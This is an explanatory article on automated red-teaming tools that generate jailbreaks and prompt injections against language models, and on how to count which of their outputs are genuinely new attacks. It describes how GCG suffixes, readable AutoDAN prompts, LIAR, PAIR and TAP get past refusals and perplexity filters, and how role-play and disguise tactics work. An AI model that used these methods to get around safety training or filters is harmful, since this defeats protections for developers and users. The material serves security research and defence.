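# Automated attack generators and whether their outputs count as new attacks

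## What attack generators produce and what "new" can mean

An attack generator is a program that writes and tests prompts meant to make a language model break its developer's rules. AI developers run these programs on their own models before release, and outside firms run them for paying clients. Both call this red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. A generator needs little or no human writing, so it can easily produce thousands of working prompts.

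That volume makes discoveries hard to count. If a vendor gives a client three thousand prompts that worked, the client can't tell from that number how many discoveries they represent. Nicola Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran up to four families of automated attack against three Anthropic models and confirmed 1,315 harmful replies from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. Franco sorts them by attack family and by kind of harm, which is the right way to study robustness but doesn't show how many separate ideas lie behind the 3,217 successes. All four families come from published papers, so the campaign found no new attacks if only a new family counts as one, but 3,217 if every success does.

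### The parts of an attack

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that diverts the model from its user's task. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user.

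The model under attack is the target. Many generators also use an attacker model, which writes the prompts, and all of them need a judge, the model or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded. In Franco's campaign, the attacker was an open-weight model without the usual refusals, because refusals to write prompts would have distorted the measurement. The final judge was a panel of models from five companies, and an attack counted as a success if it got at least four of the five votes.

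Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box access means having the target's weights and gradients, and a gradient shows how a small change to the input would shift the output. Black-box access means seeing only the replies. Nasr and colleagues add a middle case, in which the attacker sees the probabilities behind each reply but not the weights.

The figure usually reported is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test goals, or of attempts, on which the judge records a success. Whether goals or attempts are counted makes a large difference. Franco counts attempts. Against Opus 4.8, six fixed disguises applied to each of 7,826 harmful requests made 46,956 attempts, of which 80 (0.17%) succeeded. If each success was on a different goal, counting goals would give a rate of 1.02%.

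The judge matters just as much. On the same replies, pooled across two attack families, Opus 4.8 has an attack success rate of 10.39% if one vote in five is enough and 1.37% if the panel must be unanimous. At any threshold, the panel assesses only whether an attack worked, not whether anyone has seen it before.

### The loop

Generators share a basic loop in which the program proposes candidate prompts, sends them to the target, scores the replies and keeps the prompts that scored best. It builds the next batch from those and repeats until a prompt works or the query budget (the number of tries it may make) runs out. Nasr and colleagues divide each pass into four steps and use the same framework to describe gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human testers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), on an attacker model that the company trained for this purpose, describes a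 similar loop of sending a prompt, observing the response and iterating. Some methods make only one pass. Franco's persuasion attack, for example, reframes a request once and uses no feedback from the target.

Generators differ in what they change on each pass. GCG swaps single tokens (words or pieces of words), PAIR and TAP have an attacker model rewrite whole prompts, and some recent agents rewrite the attack program itself.

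*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, treats attack generation as a search through possible prompts and notes that automated search scales well but often lacks diversity. This is unsurprising, because the loop usually starts from a seed (an existing prompt, tactic or algorithm) and its score normally rewards only success. Once a prompt works, the easiest way to get another success is to vary it slightly. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* similarly reports that attacker models left to invent strategies by trial and error tend to end up with a narrow range of successful attacks. Even a generator that works properly can therefore be expected to produce a file with thousands of near-copies.

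### Four things that can be new

The wording of a prompt is the easiest thing to make new, since changing a character's name probably produces a string that has never existed before.

Many differently worded prompts can share a tactic, a reusable idea such as role-play or splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, includes a working rule that a candidate is novel at this level only if nobody can reasonably map it onto a manipulation already on the list. The rule is sensible, but it makes the answer depend on the list, so a report should include the list along with the count. The answer also depends on how specific the list's entries are. *Automating Novel Prompt Injection Discovery for Mozilla's 0din* (2026), a practitioner's account of hunting for bounties, describes a taxonomy of increasingly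 detailed categories, strategies and techniques, in which an attack can be a new technique within an old strategy.

The algorithm is the procedure that found the prompt, and *Claudini* (2026) is about novelty in the algorithm. Its coding agents write search programs instead of writing attack prompts by hand. These programs can be new even though they search for short token strings of the same general kind that GCG produces.

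Last comes the weakness, the property of the model that lets the attack through. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, complain that most surveys classify attacks by how people carry them out and say little about why they work. Their own scheme places 43 published methods under four types of weakness:

- gaps in the training data, for instance in rarer languages
- human-like habits that the model picked up in training
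- limited attention, which long or distracting input can dilute
- a tendency to carry on from an opening without reconsidering it

Some methods exploit several weaknesses. Finding 43 methods but only four weaknesses suggests that new weaknesses are much rarer than new methods, but the four categories are so broad that new weaknesses would look rare almost regardless of how often they appeared.

### New compared with what

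"New" also needs a baseline, and at least three are in common use.

The first is the generator's own seeds. An output that goes beyond them shows little more than that the program didn't just copy. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that "discovers" attacks by analysing recent research and implementing what it finds, so its attacks are new to the generator but already in the literature. In *Claudini*, one agent started with only GCG and an internet connection, and it added to that seed by finding a published attack called Probe Sampling online.

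The public record of papers, forums, prompt collections and bounty disclosures is a harder baseline. Nobody can search all of it, so calling an attack new here means only that it differs from those in a reference set, the collection of known attacks that somebody checked.

Whether an attack is new can also depend on what the client already knew. Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, have had to write rules about this. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for generative AI, requires a flaw to be original and previously unreported. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, which covers ordinary software, also generally refuses payment for flaws in client applications that its own staff have already reported. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) tightened the novelty requirement after an increase in duplicate reports.

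An attack can be new by one of these baselines but not by another. A client may have private reports of an attack that no paper describes, or may have missed one that has been on public forums for a year.

### Five hundred rewordings of one prompt

A hypothetical case shows how widely the answers can differ. A vendor seeds its generator with one published role-play prompt, which asks the target to answer as a fictional character. The generator produces 500 rewordings using a published rewriting method that the client's security team also knows, and the judge marks all 500 as successful. The team logged role-play attacks last year, traced them to the model's tendency to stay in character, and installed a filter that blocks the original prompt.

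| What could be new | Against the generator's seeds | Against the public record | Against what the client knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 500 | up to 500 | up to 500 |
| Tactic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vendor can truthfully report "500 new attacks" even though the client has learned of no new ones. The 500 prompts still have some value because they provide a lot of evidence for a single finding, that the filter detects one text but not the idea behind it.

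If the client had never heard of role-play attacks, the tactic and weakness entries in the last column would become 1. The other two columns would stay the same, since the client's ignorance doesn't alter the public record. If instead one of the 500 prompts had drifted so far from the seed that it dropped the character and worked by a tactic nobody had described, the whole tactic row would become 1. Whether the weakness row changed would depend on why that prompt worked. The headline figure would be 500 in the original example and both variations.

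### Why a buyer should care

A known attack that still works suggests a missed patch, meaning that the fix was never made, was too narrow, or was undone in a later release. Franco's figures seem to include a case of the last kind. The one-shot persuasion attack, which was already in the literature, succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1, though some of the rise may be due to the newer attacker model Franco used in the later round. The remedy for a missed patch is mostly organisational and consists of assigning the fix to someone and rerunning the old attacks at every release.

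A new attack reveals a gap that nobody was monitoring, where existing defences are likely to be weakest. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested this by removing one type of jailbreak at a time from a detector's training data and checking whether the detector still caught it. The detector was less likely to catch more distinct strategies, although differences in the amount of training data explain part of the variation. A new tactic may require the client to build a new detector and search old logs for earlier uses. OpenAI similarly says it looks for novel prompt injections against its browser agent because finding them exposes gaps in its defences and leads to specific patches.

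Vendors sell both curated attack libraries and adaptive agents. Palo Alto Networks' *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications* recommends the libraries for known flaws and the agents for novel ones. This division is reasonable, but the company sells a product in this market, and an adaptive agent may well use its whole budget rediscovering attacks already in the library.

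### Two positions

Some researchers argue that attack generators mostly recombine known patterns. *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims that earlier automated systems select, combine or refine existing strategies and cannot invent a mechanism. It exempts its own system, EvoSynth, whose agents write attack code and revise it after each failure. That exemption is more convincing for algorithms than for tactics, because the paper's own example of an attack concept in EvoSynth is a form of role-play.

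*Claudini* provides better evidence for this school because it measured how much the seeds contribute. It scored attacks by a loss, which falls as the target gets closer to producing the text the attacker wants. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it started from 33 existing methods, but got no lower than 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. Most of the progress came from recombining parts of earlier attacks and tuning their settings, and new ideas were rare. *Claudini* suggests that its set-up may have caused this, and that agents with more freedom to try half-finished ideas might do better.

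The opposing school counts any recombination that defeats a current defence as a discovery, even if its parts are old. *Claudini* supports this side too. The best earlier method got past an OpenAI safety filter on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests held back for testing, and the best agent-written method did so on 80%. Nasr and colleagues say their attacks are not fundamentally new, yet they broke 12 defences by adapting existing ideas to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of these defences, the majority of which had originally reported rates near zero.

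Some claims of novelty use the stronger sense. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red found a "novel class" of direct prompt injection, which passes text off as the model's own reasoning and worked over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI itself judged the class to be novel.

Human experts also recombine known techniques. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers, that range from single tricks to combinations of several strategies. If machine-generated attacks don't count as new because they recombine known techniques, then much of what human red-teamers are paid to produce doesn't either.

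Some results support both schools. Failure First, a small commercial outfit, compared 39 machine-evolved attacks with six human-designed attack families that it considers novel. The generator had found none of the six, but it had produced a hybrid of two familiar tactics that was missing from them. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, Anvil, had a similar result on a larger scale. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese press account, human testers had also found 30 of the 36 clusters of strategies that Anvil used, which leaves six that only Anvil found.

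Much of the disagreement disappears once each side states the level at which it is judging novelty and the baseline it is using. People who call an output "mostly recombination" are usually comparing its tactics with the public record, while people who call it "a real discovery" are usually comparing it with what the defender knew. Both descriptions can be true of the same prompt. The remaining question is whether a combination of two known tactics is itself a tactic. With 50 known tactics there are 1,225 possible pairs, so if every working pair counts, a generator could report hundreds of discoveries without a new idea among them. Counting no pairs would exclude this padding, but also Failure First's hybrid. A workable compromise is to count a working pair only when each half fails on its own against the same defence, which a vendor can check with a few more queries.

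## Gradient search over tokens (GCG)

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known white-box attack generator, and dozens of later ones build on it. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a suffix, a short string of tokens that usually reads as gibberish. It then changes the suffix one token at a time, using the target model's gradients to choose the changes.

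### What the search minimises

During the search, GCG measures how likely the target is to begin its reply by agreeing to help and restating the request, not how harmful the reply is. Zou and colleagues chose this goal because a model that starts to comply usually continues. The restatement matters because a suffix optimized only to produce a word of agreement could do so by changing the subject.

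Let x be the suffix, C(x) everything the target reads before it replies (including the request and the suffix), and t₁, t₂ and so on the tokens of the opening that the attacker wants. The loss is then

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | C(x), t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the target gives to each token of the opening after reading everything before it. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. If the target gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 6.9 (with natural logarithms). At 0.99 each, it is about 0.1, and the target will almost certainly produce the opening.

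### One step of the search

A suffix of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000, allows 640,000 single swaps. Running the target on every one of them would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to guess which are worth testing. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, one step goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position. This gives a rough estimate of what each of the 640,000 swaps would do.
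2. Keep the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which makes a shortlist of 5,120 swaps.
3. Draw 512 swaps from the shortlist at random and run the target on each to get its exact loss.
4. Adopt the swap with the lowest loss and begin again.

Each step therefore tests 0.08% of the possible swaps. The exact test is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a larger one. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, so a search for one request tests 256,000 candidates.

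GCG can also look for a universal suffix, one that works on many requests. It sums the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. The sum can also include losses from several models, which helps the suffix transfer to a model whose weights are secret.

### Where the parts came from

Very little of this was new in 2023. HotFlip, a 2017 method for fooling text classifiers, already used gradients over token choices, but it just made the swap it estimated to be best. Work on universal adversarial triggers in 2019 showed that a single string could cause errors on many different inputs. AutoPrompt, from 2020, added the shortlist and the exact test. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand came up with the trick of getting a model to open with agreement. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this earlier work and credit their results to a careful combination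 of known elements.

GCG's main change to the search was small. At each step, AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG tests replacements across all positions. With the same number of tests per step, this change raised the success rate of a single universal suffix on 100 held-out requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat from 35% to 84%. On Vicuna-7B, a weaker target, both methods reached 98%. These rates were measured in 2023 on small models from that year.

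GCG only just counts as a new algorithm, but it is a good example of a recombination that mattered. Its descendants also recombine existing techniques. Most of the 30-odd methods that *Claudini* used as baselines are variations on GCG's search. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) added simulated annealing, an old optimisation technique that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. This made little difference when a strict judge scored the replies.

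### A thousand strings with one purpose

There are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, so new wording is almost certain here and worth nothing as evidence of discovery.

The tactic is harder to classify. Every run searches for a suffix that makes the model start its response by agreeing, which people were already trying to do by hand. Zou and colleagues found one suffix that contained a legible, rough instruction to open this way, although other typical suffixes had no such meaning. If the reference set has an entry for "make the model start by agreeing", a thousand suffixes would all count as that one known tactic.

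However, suffixes with the same objective may not have the same effect. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested attacks in which the attacker writes the agreeable opening directly into the model's reply. These attacks were more successful with GCG suffixes than with a meaningless suffix. Since the opening was already in place, the GCG suffixes must do something beyond producing it, and different suffixes could in principle do different things.

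Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o score ten attacks for novelty, which they define as whether the harmful content in the target's reply is unusual. Most scores were low, and they take this as a sign that the attacks reuse familiar patterns. But a completely new kind of prompt could produce a very ordinary reply, so the scores are weak evidence of how new the prompts are.

### How suffixes work inside the model

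Looking inside the target model is a better way to find out whether a thousand suffixes are one finding. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) supplied the main tool for this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on harmful and harmless requests, then took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Removing this direction from the activations stopped 13 open models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

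Arditi and colleagues then studied one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, with 128 harmful requests. The suffix lowered activity along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The suffix also drew attention, the mechanism through which earlier tokens influence later ones, away from the request and towards itself. They warn that one suffix on one model can't establish a general mechanism, and note that an earlier study found a representation of harmfulness that suffixes barely changed. Perhaps a model can still represent a request as harmful while failing to refuse it.

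Ben-Tov and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether many suffixes work through the same mechanism. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. The attacks depended mainly on the connection from the suffix to the few formatting tokens that a chat system inserts just before the model's reply. Blocking that connection made nearly all of 1,000 successful attacks fail, while blocking the suffix's other connections only occasionally did. The researchers also copied the attention output at those formatting tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

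The strength of this effect also helps explain why some suffixes work on more requests than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how far each suffix dominated the information that the formatting tokens took in, which they call hijacking. Hijacking correlated moderately (0.55) with the share of requests a suffix worked on. *AttnGCG* (2024) reports a similar pattern during the search itself, where attention on the suffix rose alongside the success rate. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rewarded hijacking directly, the average share of requests a suffix worked on rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2-2B and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. This makes it more likely that hijacking contributes to success rather than merely accompanying it.

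A larger study also suggests that suffixes work through a common mechanism, but with more exceptions. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, ran GCG from 100 random starting points for each of 100 requests, which gave 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. They asked what predicts whether a suffix made for one request will also work on others. On three of the models, the strongest predictor was how far the suffix pushed activations away from the refusal direction. On Vicuna, this was the second strongest predictor, after how strongly the request itself activated that direction. Movement in other directions mattered less, and it made transfer more likely on two models and less likely on the other two.

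Together these features explained 69% of the variation in success on Qwen-2.5-3B but only 19% on Llama-3.2-1B. Ball and colleagues also rewarded suffixes during the search for pushing the model away from refusal. At the best setting, this raised success on Llama-3.2-1B from 1.4% to 2.1% of request-suffix pairs. The gain supports their explanation, but it is small.

The most useful result for counting attacks may be a defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's text to the formatting tokens and cut them to a tenth of their strength. On test sets of 1,500 GCG prompts, attack success fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma2-2B, 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two general tests fell by no more than 2.2 points. If one repair stops most of a large collection of suffixes, a client should probably treat the collection as one finding.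 The suffixes that still succeed might use a different mechanism or be stronger examples of the same one. An attacker who knew about the defence could search for suffixes that avoid it, as Nasr and colleagues did with the 12 defences they broke.

Not every jailbreak takes the route that GCG suffixes share. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) compared several types of jailbreak and found that their success didn't closely track how much they reduced the model's perception of harm. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one persona-based prompt succeeded 97% of the time with a fairly small reduction. Someone who tests a model only with GCG may therefore find thousands of successful suffixes and still miss other weaknesses.

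### Filtering improbable text

The usual defence against GCG is a perplexity filter, which exploits how strange GCG's suffixes look. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is under a language model. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The filter can reject any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested such a filter in *AutoDAN*. They set the threshold at a perplexity of 884, where it wrongly flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts. That is a high rate of false alarms, and they suggest sending flagged prompts to further review instead of blocking them. GCG's universal suffixes for Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of about 288,000, and the filter cut their success rate on held-out requests from 96% to zero.

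The obvious way to get past the filter is to penalise improbable text during the search. This helped only a little, because changing one word in the middle of a sentence tends to ruin the rest of it. GCG with the penalty succeeded on 87% of held-out requests when the filter was off and 21% when it was on.

Later methods get past the filter by producing fluent text. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, measured average perplexities of about 94,600 for GCG, 117 for an AutoDAN based on genetic search (a separate method from Zhu's), and 29 for AdvPrompter, a model trained to write suffixes. Their own method, LIAR, averaged about 2. It has GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write continuations of the request until one works, and it uses no gradients.

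LIAR succeeded on 33% of requests with one try and 79% with 100 tries, averaged over six targets. GCG succeeded on 86% with one suffix, but each suffix took about 15 minutes to make, while each LIAR try took less than a tenth of a second. The targets included Vicuna and Llama-2, so these rates can't be applied to current models. The results still show that a gibberish filter leaves the underlying weakness in place, because GPT-2 can get past a model's training by adding a few ordinary words.

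### The readable AutoDAN

Zhu and colleagues built their AutoDAN to combine GCG's automatic search with the readability of handwritten jailbreaks. It writes the suffix from left to right without going back to edit earlier tokens. At each position, it shortlists tokens by adding a gradient estimate of how much each would help to produce the agreeable opening to the probability a language model gives it as the next word. It then calculates exact scores for the shortlisted tokens and draws one at random, favouring the best scores. The attack goal has a lot of influence on the choice where grammar allows many words, but little where only one fits.

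The resulting suffixes had a perplexity of 12 on Vicuna-7B, well below the median of 126 for ordinary user prompts. They succeeded on 88% of held-out requests with or without the filter. A suffix the program built from a single request also worked on 78% of other requests, compared with 44% for GCG. This higher rate is consistent with the readable suffixes carrying a reusable tactic.

Zhu and colleagues report that the prompts show strategies "commonly seen in manual jailbreak attacks", although the program started with no jailbreaks or list of strategies. Some prompts move the request into a fictional setting, a foreign language or a piece of code. Others give many detailed instructions about format or quotation, so that refusing would also mean disobeying them. Earlier research on handwritten jailbreaks had described both groups.

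This is probably rediscovery without copying to a large extent, but Zhu and colleagues give selected examples and don't count how many outputs use each strategy. The program also had more to draw on than "from scratch" suggests, because its readability score came from a language model. In the main examples this was Vicuna, whose developers trained it on ChatGPT's responses. The training data of a model like that could easily have included human role-play prompts, and the score would then be higher for text that resembles them.

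By the baselines set out earlier, these tactics are new relative to the generator's seeds, since it had none, but they were already in the public record. Still, if a search given no examples of human tricks keeps producing role-play, then role-play is probably popular because something in the model makes it work, and not just because people copy one another.

### Results on models from 2024 to 2026

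GCG's success rates from 2023 don't carry over to newer models. Tan and colleagues ran GCG on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-4o judged the attacks successful on 4.0% of a standard set of harmful requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests. GCG succeeded more often against two much smaller models, with rates on the standard set of 63% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 40% for Llama-3.2-1B.

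Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but the three models also differ in their training. The search was also smaller than the original, with 20,000 tests (100 candidates per step for 200 steps) instead of 256,000. A full search might have done better on the larger model.

Part of the decline also comes from how studies judge success. Many early studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that rule, Tan and colleagues would have reported 93% for Qwen2.5-0.5B instead of 63%. Such a rule can count harmless replies as successes. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a universal GCG suffix made Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B answer agreeably, but about unrelated topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. The replies' average harmfulness was below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared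 with 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Results for prompt injection are also mixed. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts GCG to attack AI agents that handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. It places optimised tokens on both sides of a fixed malicious instruction and counts an attack as successful only if the agent carries out the unauthorised action. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts against Qwen3-4B, while the black-box method TAP reached 45.2%. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's lower rate to its unstable search when compute is limited.

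With more computing power and an easier goal, descendants of GCG can still be very effective. *Claudini* tested them on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The attack only had to make the model output one fixed word, and the best existing method succeeded on 82% of 50 held-out tasks after automatic tuning. The methods written by the coding agents reached 100%. Forcing one word is much easier than getting an agent to move money, but the result shows that a low score from a short GCG run isn't good evidence that a model is robust.

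All of these targets have open weights, because GCG can't run without gradients. An outside vendor testing a closed model must either get access to the weights from the client or make suffixes on another model and hope they transfer. Hofer and colleagues found that injections made on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5.

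## Attacker models that rewrite prompts (PAIR and TAP)

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) use an attacker model that writes prompts in ordinary prose and revises them after seeing the target's replies. Both need only black-box access, not gradients, so an outside vendor can attack a closed model through the same interface that customers use.

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, introduced PAIR. For each harmful goal it repeats four steps:

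1. The attacker model, which has the goal and instructions on how to attack, writes a prompt.
2. The target replies to that prompt alone, without seeing any earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If so, the search ends.
4. If not, the prompt, reply and score join the attacker's conversation history. The attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve, then a new prompt.

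PAIR runs this loop in several parallel streams, which are separate conversations about the same goal. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of three steps each, so a goal takes at most 90 queries, compared with the 256,000 candidates in a GCG search. They preferred many short streams because a stream was most likely to succeed on its first or second query. In streams of more than 50 steps, the attacker tended to get stuck in a loop.

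### What TAP adds

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's streams into a branching search called TAP. The attacker starts by writing four variations of the harmful request. Before TAP sends anything to the target, the judge discards variations that no longer ask for the same information. The target answers the remaining prompts, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise TAP keeps up to ten of the best-scoring prompts, the attacker writes four variations of each, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per step and no pruning.

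A single goal can produce many related prompts this way. The first round yields 4 and the second 16. After that, the ten prompts kept from each round yield 40 in the next, so ten rounds give at most 4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340 prompts. Mehrotra and colleagues give a looser upper bound of 400. All 340 come from one request and one attacker with one set of instructions.

Most searches are much shorter, and the average was below 30 queries on most targets. A search stops at its first success, so it returns only one working prompt per goal. If a vendor runs TAP once per goal, its count of successes is therefore the number of goals TAP achieved, not the number of tactics it found.

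Branching and pruning both raised TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo, and pruning also reduced the number of queries. With both, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 goals with an average of 22.5 queries. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the search many times to compensate. When TAP didn't prune off-topic prompts, success fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts were taking up some of the ten slots for surviving prompts.

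TAP's algorithm is a small but effective recombination of earlier ideas. It needs only a few more lines of code than PAIR, and Mehrotra and colleagues compare its branching to Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method in which a model explores several reasoning paths.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful goals with Mixtral, an open-weight model, as the attacker. It succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4. It mostly failed against Llama-2 (4%) and two early Claude models (3% and 0%). Ten popular handwritten jailbreak templates averaged 56% on Vicuna but only 3% on GPT-4, where PAIR did much better by tailoring its prompts to each goal.

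TAP beat PAIR on nearly every target in Mehrotra and colleagues' comparison. TAP achieved 94% of goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude 3 Opus, while PAIR achieved 78% and 24%. GPT-4 judged the replies for those figures. When the researchers judged the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 40 percentage points to 18.

These rates are now history, since all the targets date from 2023 or 2024.

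### Where known patterns enter

The PAIR and TAP papers both print the attacker model's instructions. PAIR has three versions, built around role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. Chao and colleagues took these approaches from an existing study of persuasion as a jailbreak method. Each version contains sample attacks and explains why they should work. *All in How You Ask for It*, a 2024 paper on a simpler attack, calls the instructions "highly sophisticated and complex".

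TAP's instructions to its attacker model first recommend disguising sensitive words and using role-play, and then call for creative approaches. They include two sample attacks, an emotional role-play scenario and a word-substitution game. Mehrotra and colleagues say that TAP doesn't require existing jailbreaks as input. The user needn't supply any, but the attacker model is given these two samples from the start. If the baseline is the generator's own seeds, a role-play prompt from PAIR or TAP is new only in its wording.

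Several experiments have varied the attacker's instructions. When Chao and colleagues ran PAIR's three versions separately against Vicuna, the role-play version found 82 jailbreaks, compared with 88 for the full system. In another test, removing the sample attacks cut success from 93% to 76%, and the prompts seemed to the researchers more direct and less creative. A similar change lowered TAP's success on GPT-4 Turbo only from 84% to 82%, but raised the average number of queries from 22.5 to 35.0. TAP's shortened instructions still recommended disguise and role-play, so this result doesn't show what the attacker would do without those suggestions.

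Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used 13,311 tactics and about 50,500 harmful requests that other researchers had collected from the internet, and put one of each into the attacker's instructions for every attempt. Random pairs succeeded in 8.8% of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B. When a small learning algorithm chose the pairs, favouring combinations like those that had already worked, the rate rose to 45.0%. The attacker model was the same in both cases. Some of the gain came from choosing requests that the target was more willing to answer, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of tactics alone.

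A second test by Zymet and colleagues fixed the goals and let the algorithm choose only the tactic. The algorithm succeeded on 93.4% of 400 goals against Llama-3-70B within 150 tries per goal, compared with 24.4% for TAP and 21.5% for PAIR. The comparison is rough because the TAP and PAIR figures come from an earlier paper that may have allowed fewer tries. It still suggests that supplying the right known tactic can work better than having the attacker find one by trial and error.

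*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) instead keeps human-written strategies to a minimum. Its attacker proposes 1,000 to 10,000 prompts in a single step, and the program keeps the ones that work best. Because this also removes PAIR's cycle of reply and revision, comparing the two methods can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

None of these experiments removes every named tactic, keeps the loop, and then sorts the successful prompts by tactic, so it is untested whether PAIR or TAP would still rely on role-play. They probably would, because Zhu and colleagues' readable AutoDAN produced fictional settings without any list of strategies.

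Deleting tactics from the attacker's instructions would still leave them in its training data. People were sharing role-play jailbreaks online in 2022, before developers released the attacker models in these papers. The training data for a model trained in 2026 probably also includes descriptions of PAIR and TAP, and perhaps their sample attacks. Training data is a plausible source of the attacker's tactics, but these studies don't measure how much it contributes.

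The judge limits what the search can find. TAP's off-topic check rejects a prompt unless it is recognisably a request for the same information as the original. Splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces would usually fail this check, because each piece is a request for something else. A very thorough disguise might fail too. Both programs also send the target each prompt in isolation, which rules out tactics that build up over several turns. Running the search for longer would not uncover unfamiliar tactics of either kind.

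The judge's scores could also steer the search towards familiar attacks, if partial successes of a familiar kind score higher. One of Mehrotra and colleagues' tests suggests that this effect is small. They replaced the ten-point scale with yes or no, so all failed prompts tied and TAP chose arbitrarily which to keep. TAP's success rate was 86%, compared with 84% on the ten-point scale, a difference of one goal. However, TAP doesn't have to drop low scorers until after 20 prompts, and many searches had ended by then. A judge can do more damage by stopping the search too soon. TAP's success rate fell to 4% with GPT-3.5 as the judge, because GPT-3.5 often rated failures as successes.

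### What the target's replies can add

The target's replies are the most likely source of anything new, because they are specific to that target. If a refusal cites part of the prompt as the problem, the attacker can change that part or try another approach. Usually this will produce new wording or a switch between familiar tactics. To find a new tactic, the attacker would need replies that expose a quirk of the target that nobody has listed, and would then have to work out how to exploit it.

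PAIR's results suggest that feedback played a limited role. The attacker writes the first prompt in each stream before seeing any reply, so feedback can't explain successes at that step. Each stream has three steps, so the attacker can revise only twice. Removing the written assessment of what to improve lowered success from 93% to 87%, a smaller drop than removing the sample attacks caused, although the attacker could still see the target's replies.

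More rounds of adaptation may not make the prompts more varied either. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes three runs in which the attacker's prompts became less varied over 12 rounds and shifted towards hypothetical framing.

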